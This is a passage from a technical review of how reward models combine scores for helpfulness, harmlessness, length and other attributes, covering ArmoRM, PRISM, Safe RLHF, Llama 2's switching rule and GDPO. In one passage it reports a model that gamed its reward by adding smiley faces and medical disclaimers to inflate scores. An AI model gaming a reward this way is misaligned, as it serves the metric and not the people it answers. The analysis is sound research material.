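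## Rating data on weights that vary with the prompt and the person

If one set of weights can't predict people's choices, a developer can keep the weighted sum and let the weights vary with the prompt or the person. Researchers have built reward models of both kinds and measured how much the weights behind people's ratings differ.

### A network that sets the weights for each prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, sets its weights after reading the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites an unsafe response and matters much less for a maths problem. They built the model in four steps:

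1. They took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and froze it. They then fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from its internal representation of the prompt and response.
2. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score. They chose each multiple so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data.
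3. They added a gating network, a small neural network that reads the representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.
4. They trained the gating network on choices between responses from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and left the 19 scores unchanged.

With g for the weights from the gating network, the reward is:

R = g₁(prompt) × r₁′ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × r₁₉′, where r′ = r − λ × verbosity

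The correction is necessary because most of the ratings rise with length and the gating network's weights, unlike NVIDIA's, can't be negative for verbosity. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a response with scores of 3 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity gets a corrected helpfulness score of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, while an equally helpful response with 2 for verbosity gets 2. But each λ is the same for every prompt, so verbosity lowers the helpfulness score at the same rate even when the user has asked for a long story.

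The gating network takes the prompt as input but not the response, so ArmoRM still uses an ordinary weighted sum for any single prompt. This is reasonable if preferences are additive once the prompt is fixed, a case of conditional additive independence. Choosing weights by prompt doesn't help with the request about someone else's locked phone, because no weights on the raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores give the general account a higher score than every other response.

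The table compares ArmoRM's accuracy on RewardBench with that of the Bradley-Terry model it started from. The overall score includes some older test sets at half weight.

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Difficult chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Older test sets | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

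We can't tell how much of the 5.4-point gain came from the gating network, because ArmoRM also had the ratings, the verbosity correction and more training on choices. A test of the gating network alone would train a single set of weights on the same choices, using the same 19 corrected scores, but the paper's main results don't include that version. The closest comparison is in *ENCORE*, where a small network that varied the weights with the prompt did only slightly better than equal weights.

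Other designs have since overtaken ArmoRM. Later in 2024, the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored higher on RewardBench with a single overall output, though it had almost nine times as many parameters. Some developers now write a rubric for each prompt, which, like ArmoRM, changes the weights from prompt to prompt. Others use generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of the responses before judging them.

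A model's critique may not reliably explain how it made the trade-off. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model picked the same response as people did, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, they judged each critique by how well its main points matched a human critique of the same pair, so some of the "flawed" critiques may come from a model that weighed the attributes differently but reached the same verdict.

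### Fitting one user's weights from a few choices

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, derive attributes from choices alone, without the ratings on named attributes that ArmoRM needs. For each of 550,000 pairs of responses, they subtracted the internal representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and kept the first 100 directions. Each direction gives every response a score, so it can serve as an attribute.

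To adapt the model to a new user, they take a few of the user's choices and calculate each direction's Bradley-Terry loss on them. The weights are:

weight on a direction ∝ e^(−loss)

A direction that gives both responses in every pair the same score has a loss of 0.69. A direction that usually ranks the responses as the user does might have a loss of 0.2, which would give it 1.6 times as much weight.

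They tested this on RewardBench's categories, with 15 example choices from each, and on five narrower categories such as humour and scientific rigour, with 5 examples from each. As a control, they adapted random directions in the same way. The table gives the better result from two kinds of random direction.

| Test and starting model | Single score, not adapted | Random directions, adapted | Directions from the data, adapted |
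|---|---|---|---|
| Five narrow categories, Gemma 2B | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Five narrow categories, Llama 3 8B | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

Random directions accounted for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained in the first row, so most of that gain came from the examples of the choices to be predicted. The results were unstable with only three examples.

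The "users" in these tests are benchmark categories, such as humour. Preferences within a category are unusually consistent, because much the same quality presumably determines which response is preferred in every pair. A real person cares about both humour and rigour, to different degrees, and sometimes chooses carelessly.

The directions also have no names, so an analyst couldn't ask anyone for a swing weight on one. Luo and colleagues did not examine each direction to see what it measures, and a single direction in the Gemma model did best on both humour and user-friendliness.

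### How far people's weights differ

The best evidence on real people comes from PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people living in 35 countries. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the person who wrote it rated each response from 1 to 100. The researchers measured twelve features of the text, such as its length and the number of refusal phrases, and estimated how much each feature changed the rating among responses to the same prompt.

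Length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. This weight was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and rose with prompt length. Refusal phrases lowered ratings by 2.1 points on average, but the penalty was 1.2 points smaller on controversial topics.

The weights also differed between people. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and the standard deviation of this weight across people was 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal, and 16% give length at least 1.7 times the average weight. For most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

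This makes an individual's weights very hard to estimate. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Their simulations gave similarly low correlations even when the differences between people were real and stable.

Personal weights were therefore of little use for prediction. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly, and fitting weights to each person lowered this by 0.02 percentage points. The most useful personal information was people's written feedback on other conversations, which added 0.13 points. A better model of everyone's pooled ratings, without any personal information, added 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up study that recruited 530 of the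 participants again two years later and found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on an individual's choices.

These figures may understate how much personal weights could help. Text features are crude stand-ins for attributes such as correctness, and half of the responses had at most 57 words, which left less room for tastes to differ. But the evidence for stable differences depends on a statistical model's assumptions. An estimate that needed fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out zero variation in length weights.

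Before the conversations, participants had also stated how important seven attributes were to them, but these statements didn't improve the predictions. However, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. This resembles the difference between importance ratings and swing weights, since someone who asks for a shorter answer has a particular change in mind, as does someone giving a swing weight.

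### Judges who agree on the attributes

People who disagree about which response is better may see the attributes differently or weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes in language models that act as judges. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute.

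They then fitted weights that predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute judgements. Each judge's weights were almost the same in separate halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but the correlation between two judges' weights averaged only 0.61. For one pair of home workout plans, all 19 judges in the analysis found plan B more specific, and the 18 with consistent answers found plan A more insightful. The 19 judges still split 11 to 8 on which plan was better.

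The split may not come from different weights, because the judges reported only which plan had more of an attribute, not how much more. Two judges with identical weights could pick different winners if one saw a bigger gap in insight. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most influential attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in a very small study of people. Seven raters compared 21 pairs and agreed with one another on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute judgements. The researchers had selected pairs on which the language models disagreed, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much people's weights differ in general.

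The weights also depended on the source of the pairs. Verbosity was associated with the preferred response in one dataset and the rejected one in another. The judges' own overall verdicts agreed with the datasets' labels 66.5% of the time on average. When the researchers fitted separate weights for each of the 17 datasets, average agreement rose to 72.0%, though a single set of weights fitted to all the datasets might have achieved part of that gain.

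### Why fitted weights vary

A decision analyst who found different weights for two groups of prompts would look for a simpler explanation before concluding that people's trade-offs had changed. The easiest one to check is a difference in the range of the scores.

Suppose a reader always values a point of harmlessness as much as a point of helpfulness. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 4 for every type of prompt, but harmlessness runs from 0 to 4 in responses about medicines and only from 3.6 to 4 in responses about recipes. If the developer uses a local scale for each group, the correct weight on harmlessness is 0.50 for medicines and 0.09 for recipes. Converting both weights back to value per raw point removes the difference.

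This can't be the whole explanation in PRISM, because Chen and colleagues measured each feature in the same units for every conversation. The range could still matter if value rises nonlinearly, for example if extra length is worth more among short responses than among long ones.

A number that looks like a preference weight can also depend on the available options. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) use mixing coefficients to combine specialist models, each trained for one objective. They note that someone who always gives two objectives equal weight may still need different coefficients for safe and risky prompts, because the attainable trade-offs differ. On one task, setting the coefficients equal to the person's weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility. A change in the best coefficients from prompt to prompt is therefore not evidence that the person's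 preferences have changed.

The weights may also appear to vary because the data lack an attribute. Suppose readers value each point of completeness at 2 and each point of verbosity at −0.5 on all prompts, but nobody has rated completeness. In answers to how-to questions, each extra point of verbosity brings half a point of completeness, so the fitted weight on verbosity is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. In answers to yes-or-no questions, extra words add nothing, so the fitted weight is −0.5. The sign changes even though the readers' trade-offs are constant. To check this explanation, the developer can have annotators rate completeness and then refit the weights. If it is right, the weight on verbosity will be −0.5 for both kinds of question.

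Preferential independence may also fail. Suppose a reader wants a full answer if it is correct but sees no value in more detail if it is wrong. She values each point of brevity at 1 and each point of completeness at half the correctness score, so a point of completeness is worth 2 when correctness is 4 and nothing when correctness is 0. On easy prompts, where nearly all responses are correct, the fitted weight on completeness is about 2. On hard prompts, where half of the pairs contain two correct responses and half contain two wrong ones, the weight is about 1.

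A gating network would learn these two weights and still be wrong on every pair from the hard prompts, because a completeness weight of 1 is too low for correct responses and too high for wrong ones. To test for this, the developer can keep the prompt fixed, vary correctness, and show the reader two responses, one scoring 4 for completeness and 1 for brevity, the other 2 and 3. She should pick the more complete response when both are correct (9 to 7) and the shorter one when both are wrong (3 to 1). No weights that depend only on the prompt can reproduce both choices.

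Finally, different people may have written the two groups of prompts. If programmers write most of the coding prompts and like short answers, length will have a lower weight on coding prompts even if nobody's preferences depend on the topic. Having the same people judge both groups would settle this. Chen and colleagues checked for the opposite error, in which people seem to differ only because they write different prompts. The variation in people's length weights barely changed when they controlled for the type of conversation and the length of the prompt.

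### Trade-offs without a stable rate

All these explanations assume that each person has a rate at which she would trade one attribute for another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not always true. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

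A small improvement can distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two countries were equally good for her, a slightly higher income in one should make her prefer it, so if she is still undecided, they were not tied.

A developer could run the same test on annotators. Suppose they split evenly between responses A and B, and 95% prefer a slightly improved version of A to the original. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 95% should also prefer the improved version to B. If only 55% do, no set of scores can fit all three results. That result would be consistent with a gap, but annotators may also make more errors when they compare very different responses.

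Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a chatbot has to respond somehow, and therefore has to choose whether or not the values are comparable. In their model of human decisions, a person first evaluates the options on each value separately, then compares the values as far as she can, and then applies a decision rule that works even if some options remain unranked. On this view, she has no exact rate for trading one value against another, so her choice can't reveal one.

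Such a rule could apply to the request about someone else's locked phone. Suppose the developer can say only that the weight on harmlessness is between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on helpfulness.

| Response (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Score if harmlessness has 0.4 | Score if harmlessness has 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions (4,0) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Flat refusal (0,4) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
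| General account (2,2) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

No response is better than another at every weight in the range. A developer who picks the response with the best worst-case score would choose the general account, which no single pair of weights would select on these scores.

The worst-case score is a single number for each response, so a developer can train on it like any other reward. A developer can therefore still use an aggregation rule for training when values are incomparable, though incomparability may be a reason to choose one that isn't a weighted sum. The developer still has to justify the limits of 0.4 and 0.6.

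### The cost of flexible weights

ArmoRM's gating network has about 6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 19 for a fixed set of weights. Fitting more numbers makes it easier to fit errors in the annotators' choices.

Cao and colleagues show how this happens when data are scarce. They fitted 87 weights for each dataset from 32 labelled pairs, and two of the four judges they tested became slightly less accurate. With 256 pairs, all four improved by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

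Fine-tuning the whole judge can also work better than fitting new weights when there is more data. When they used all the training pairs, it did so for three of the four judges, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. They suggest that one set of weights per dataset may miss trade-offs that depend on the query or on interactions between attributes. But fine-tuning can also improve how accurately a judge scores each attribute, so the gap can't be attributed to varying weights alone.

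More data won't correct errors that annotators share. Suppose annotators often miss bugs in long programs and pick the program with the friendlier explanation. A gating network trained on these choices can learn to give correctness little weight for code. A single set of weights is less vulnerable because it must also fit choices about history and cooking, where annotators may notice errors more easily.

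Flexible weights are also harder to audit. Anyone can use NVIDIA's five published weights to work out that a half-correct expert explanation may outscore a correct simple one. With a gating network, an auditor would have to repeat that check for every kind of prompt, and rewording a prompt could change the result. For example, the network might give safety a low weight when a user presents a dangerous request as a chemistry exercise. ArmoRM at least outputs its weights, so a developer can record them and look for such cases, which isn't possible with a fine-tuned judge that gives only a verdict.

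A compromise is to use a few fixed sets of weights, one for each type of prompt, as RUBAS does with its three types of task. An auditor can quickly read all twelve weights, but she also has to check how the system sorts prompts into types. If it classed a harmful request as benign, the response's reward would depend mostly on helpfulness.

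## Training experiments on combining learned reward scores

Rating data can show how well a formula predicts people's choices, but not how a language model will behave after training on that formula. Researchers have tested this by training models on several scores at once and varying how the scores are combined. They measured most of the results with automatic scores or model judges, so the experiments provide more evidence about each formula's effects than about whether people want those effects.

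### Separate rewards for parts of a response

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, kept the weighted sum but scored short pieces of text as well as whole responses. They trained a small language model, T5-large, to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in sample answers, and the researchers used these marks to train three reward models:

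- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence, a stretch of text between commas or semicolons.
- The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence.
- The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer.

The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Relevance and completeness have the same weight but aren't equally important, because an answer with eight sub-sentences receives eight relevance rewards and only one completeness reward.

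Scoring by segment also affects length. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight once for each sub-sentence. If we ignore completeness, adding this sentence raises the total reward by 0.1 when the relevance weight is 0.2, and lowers it by 0.1 when the weight is 0.3. A small change in one weight can therefore determine whether padding raises the reward.

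Wu and colleagues trained models with three different weights on relevance and kept the weights on the other two attributes fixed. They scored the models' outputs with the same reward models used in training.

| Weight on relevance | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
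| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Answers were 46% longer with the lowest relevance weight than with the highest. Factuality changed by 10 points even though its weight stayed at 0.5, probably because a model that avoids irrelevant text also copies less from the passages. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text and its answers became 76% longer.

People also compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on overall preferences. They preferred the answers from the model with three rewards in 61 of 200 cases (30.5%) and the other model's answers in 49 (24.5%), with ties in the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. The models differed in both the kind of feedback and the number of rewards, so even a clear win would not have shown that a weighted sum is the right way to combine attributes.

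### The Llama 2 switching rule

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models using two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each giving a score between 0 and 1. Meta used one of the two scores as the reward for each response instead of adding them. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the result to log-odds and rescaled it to keep training stable.

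This gives one attribute a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The weights depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, but also on the response's safety score. An unsafe response gets no credit for being helpful, which is impossible in a weighted sum with a positive weight on helpfulness.

The rule isn't a strict veto, however. Suppose a prompt has no tag and one response has a safety score of 0.14, which becomes its reward. Another response has a safety score of 0.99 but a helpfulness score of only 0.10, so its reward is 0.10. The unsafe response gets the higher reward because the rule treats safety and helpfulness scores as if they were in the same units. A developer could prevent this by subtracting a large constant from the reward of every response whose safety score is below the threshold.

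The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the rule scores the missed responses on helpfulness alone, whereas a weighted sum would still lower the reward for a mediocre safety score.

### A weight set by a limit on harm

A developer may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method based on such a limit. Annotators compared responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C on the harmlessness comparisons and safety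 labels.

The labels give the cost score a meaningful zero point, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack. Training pushes the cost above 0 for unsafe responses and below 0 for safe ones. The aim is then:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ −d

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, training maximises R − λC, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that read images, gives the update:

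ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average C + d)

Here α is a step size. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which makes harm count for more, and falls when the average cost is under it. Training also divides by 1 + λ, so the weights on helpfulness and cost are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). For example, the weights are equal when λ is 1, and they are 0.2 and 0.8 when λ is 4.

The multiplier is therefore a weight, but nobody judged how important harm is to get it. Suppose a model can either give working instructions, with a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of 2, or refuse, with a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −2. If the limit on average cost is 0 and we leave out the KL penalty, the most helpful permitted model does each half the time. The multiplier has to make the two responses equally good:

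4 − 2λ = 0 + 2λ, so λ = 1

If the instructions had a helpfulness of 8, λ would be 2, which doubles the weight on harm relative to helpfulness even though the harm and the limit are the same. Economists call λ a shadow price because it measures how much helpfulness the developer could gain by loosening the limit slightly. Unlike a swing weight, which depends on what a person wants, λ depends on what the language model can do.

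Like other methods that judge a model only by its averages, this one does not favor a model that always gives a general account, with a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 0. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every response, then to the average instead, because the stricter version is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the trained model is not formally guaranteed to meet even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

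Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the resulting models against the starting model. Multipliers of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Multipliers of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable one.

Despite this result, a fixed weight can in theory do as well as an adjustable one. With the KL penalty and ideal training, the most helpful model that respects the limit also maximises R − λC for one particular fixed λ. The gap in the experiment must therefore come from the course of training, a good value of λ that was not among the seven tested, or noise in the judgements. An adjustable multiplier saves the developer from searching for that value, which is useful even if the final formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

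Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round used new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful responses, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the multiplier.

### A curve with a threshold

Another alternative to a weighted sum of raw scores is to apply a nonlinear function to each score before adding it. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) based this function on the Inada conditions from economics, which assume that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before and that the first units are extremely valuable. The researchers argue that a developer should likewise care a lot about very low scores and little about raising scores that are already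 high.

Their transformation of a score r has three parameters:

- The threshold τ is the level that counts as satisfactory.
- The penalty β is the slope below the threshold, where the transformed score is β(r − τ).
- The curvature γ controls how fast the curve flattens above the threshold. When γ is 1, the transformed score there is ln(r − τ + 1), and when γ is 0, it is simply r − τ.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0, a penalty of 2 and a curvature of 1, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. The raw scores add up to 1 for each response. After the transformation, the harmful response totals 3 − 4 = −1, and the other totals 0.5 + ln 1.5 ≈ 0.91.

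Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, was both the language model and the starting point for the two reward models. The preference data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A larger Gemma model compared the responses with those from a model trained on the plain sum. The win rates in the table exclude ties.

| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
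|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and curvature | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| Curvature only | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
| Penalty only | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

With ties included, the full version won 34% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%, still a clear improvement with no loss of helpfulness. But the plain sum was a weak baseline. The model trained on it had learned to inflate its scores by adding smiley faces and medical disclaimers to answers about hot dog toppings. The researchers also tuned the three parameters but gave the plain sum equal weights. A fairer comparison would include a search for the best fixed weight on harmlessness.

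With curvature alone, the model started to evade questions and lost almost every helpfulness comparison that wasn't a tie. Flattening the high harmlessness scores reduces the reward for being even more harmless, which should have given the model more reason to be helpful, so the outcome of a training run evidently depends on more than the shape of the reward.

The threshold is also the same for every prompt, although scores learned from pairwise choices have no common zero point. The log-sigmoid sum instead uses a reference response for each prompt, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a single threshold more principled and easier to scale.

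The method provides one of the single-attribute curves used in multi-attribute utility theory, but it still adds the results, so it can't represent an interaction between helpfulness and harmlessness. No matter how steep the penalty for harmfulness is, working nerve agent instructions get a higher reward than garbled ones with the same harmlessness score, because they score higher on helpfulness.

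### Normalising each reward separately

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

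Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information when the reward is a sum. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two attributes. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case the better response leads on both attributes rather than one.

Their alternative normalises each score within the group before adding. With w for the weights, the advantage of a response is:

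A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + … + wₙ × (rₙ − meanₙ)/sdₙ

In the example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. A last step then rescales the advantages across all the prompts in a batch.

In tests on calling software tools, the new method did somewhat better than GRPO. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, it averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its responses were in the correct format, compared with 76.3%. On coding tasks with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but the new one produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

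However, normalising separately changes what a fixed weight means. Dividing a score by its standard deviation has the same effect as dividing its weight by that number, and the standard deviation is different for every prompt. The tool experiment gives a good illustration, because its correctness score runs from −3 to 3 and its format score from 0 to 1. Suppose a group contains just two responses:

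| | Correct call, wrong format | Wrong call, correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness score | 3 | −3 |
| Format score | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of raw scores | 3 | −2 |
| Advantage when GRPO normalises the sum | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Advantage when each score is normalised | 0 | 0 |

In the raw scores, correctness counts six times as much as format. When each attribute is normalised separately, the two responses tie. They would also tie if the correctness scores were 0.1 and 0, because in a group of two, any difference on an attribute counts the same after normalisation, whatever its size.

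The effect is less drastic in larger groups, but the weights still shift. Suppose 16 responses get pass-or-fail scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a weight of 1. If half of them are helpful, the gap between a pass and a fail on helpfulness becomes 1.9. If 15 are harmless, the gap on harmlessness becomes 4.0. Harmlessness then counts for about twice as much as helpfulness, whereas the two would count equally if half of the responses were harmful. This unintended change doesn't appear in the published weights.

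This is the local scale from the experiments on importance ratings, with the standard deviation in place of the range. A person who values each raw point at a constant rate would have to multiply each weight by the standard deviation for that prompt, which undoes the normalisation. GRPO avoids this problem within a group because it divides the whole sum by one number, but it still magnifies small differences on some prompts and shrinks large ones on others, so it changes how much each prompt counts.

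*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, objects instead to the raw sum, because scores with a high variance can dominate it even when the developer gave other scores substantial weights. This is a problem when the units are arbitrary, as with scores learned from pairwise choices, but if the units mean something, as when each point is worth the same to a user, a score that varies more should have more influence. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent by normalising each score separately and then weighting the normalised scores. Weights copied from a system that adds raw scores will produce a different trade-off in a system like this one.

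### Why changing a weight may do little

Liu and colleagues also trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of overlong responses barely changed until the weight reached 0.25. They explain that length is much easier to improve than correctness, so the model learns to shorten its responses regardless of the weight.

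A simpler reason may be that the weight on length was too large. With a weight of 0.5, a long response has a higher expected reward than a short one only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which is true of few problems. With a weight of 0.25, the threshold is 25 points. The larger weights all rewarded the model for keeping its answers short almost regardless of accuracy, which the developers presumably didn't intend. If they had asked themselves how much accuracy they would give up for a response under the limit, as in the trade-off method, they would have started with a much smaller weight.

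Changing the formula had a larger effect than most changes in weights. In the conditional version, a response gets the point for length only if its answer is correct. The table gives results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a weight of 1 on length.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
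| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward is an interaction because it multiplies correctness by brevity. A weighted sum gives a short wrong answer the same credit for brevity as a short correct one, though most people would agree that brevity doesn't make a wrong answer more useful. With the conditional reward, lowering the weight on length also steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as expected. The accuracy gains are less certain because AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the case for the interaction doesn't depend on them.

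### Objectives that get worse during training

One part of a combined reward can fall during training even when the total rises. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They count a training run as showing interference if one score falls clearly from its peak while another improves. They compared their own method of combining objectives with nine existing ones, including a weighted sum, a Lagrange multiplier and a Tchebycheff method. For their main test, they trained three small models with each method to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly.

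Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the score that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, only the weighted sum caused interference, and accuracy ended 0.20 below its peak. That counts against the weighted sum, although it was a single run.

To check that the other objectives were lowering accuracy, the researchers also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on an equally weighted sum of all three scores. Similar losses occurred in other tasks. In a summarisation test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of important content they covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

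Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula for one small step of training:

change in an attribute's average score ≈ step size × covariance of that score with the total reward

The covariance is calculated across the model's own responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Leaving clarity aside, suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.20 and a covariance of −0.15 with conciseness. If both weights are 1, the covariance of accuracy with the total is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, so accuracy rises. Raising the weight on conciseness to 1.5 changes this covariance to 0.20 − 0.225 = −0.025, so accuracy falls.

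The same weights can raise an attribute at one stage of training and lower it at another. If the variance of accuracy later drops to 0.10 and its covariance with conciseness is −0.12, the equal weights that at first increased accuracy now reduce it.

The formula did not predict the main result, though. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.50 to 0.36 with the weighted sum, even though accuracy had a negative covariance with the total on fewer than 1% of training prompts. Lu and Jiang say such mismatches arise because the formula describes only a single step. The formula worked better on an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts and declined.

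The paper's own method raises an attribute's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. In the strongest setting, final accuracy on the mathematics problems was 0.435 instead of 0.358, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so a larger fixed weight on accuracy might have produced some of this gain. The method didn't prevent the collapse in the summaries.

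A score can also fall because of the weights, even when training works as intended. With equal weights, losing 0.14 of accuracy increases the total whenever conciseness and clarity together gain more than 0.14. A model that makes this trade is doing what the formula rewards, so the mistake is probably in the weights. If the model could have kept its accuracy without losing anything on the other two scores, the training is at fault. The same formula led to different results on different models, which suggests that training problems are at least part of the explanation.

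### Choosing between trained models

Some comparisons between trained models don't require a judgement about trade-offs. With the separate length reward on AIME, normalising each score separately gave more correct answers and fewer overlong ones than GRPO, so it dominates GRPO on these two attributes. Switching to the conditional reward then raised accuracy by 4.6 points but made another 12.1% of responses too long. Someone who needs the right answer would probably accept that trade-off, but someone who pays for every token might not.

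Researchers often settle such questions by their choice of success measure. Maura-Rivero and colleagues replaced a weighted sum in training, but they selected their parameters by an equally weighted average of the win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness on validation data. On the test results in the table above, that average is 0.635 for the full transformation and 0.625 for the version with only the penalty. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness instead of 0.5, the penalty-only version would score higher, by 0.62 to 0.61.

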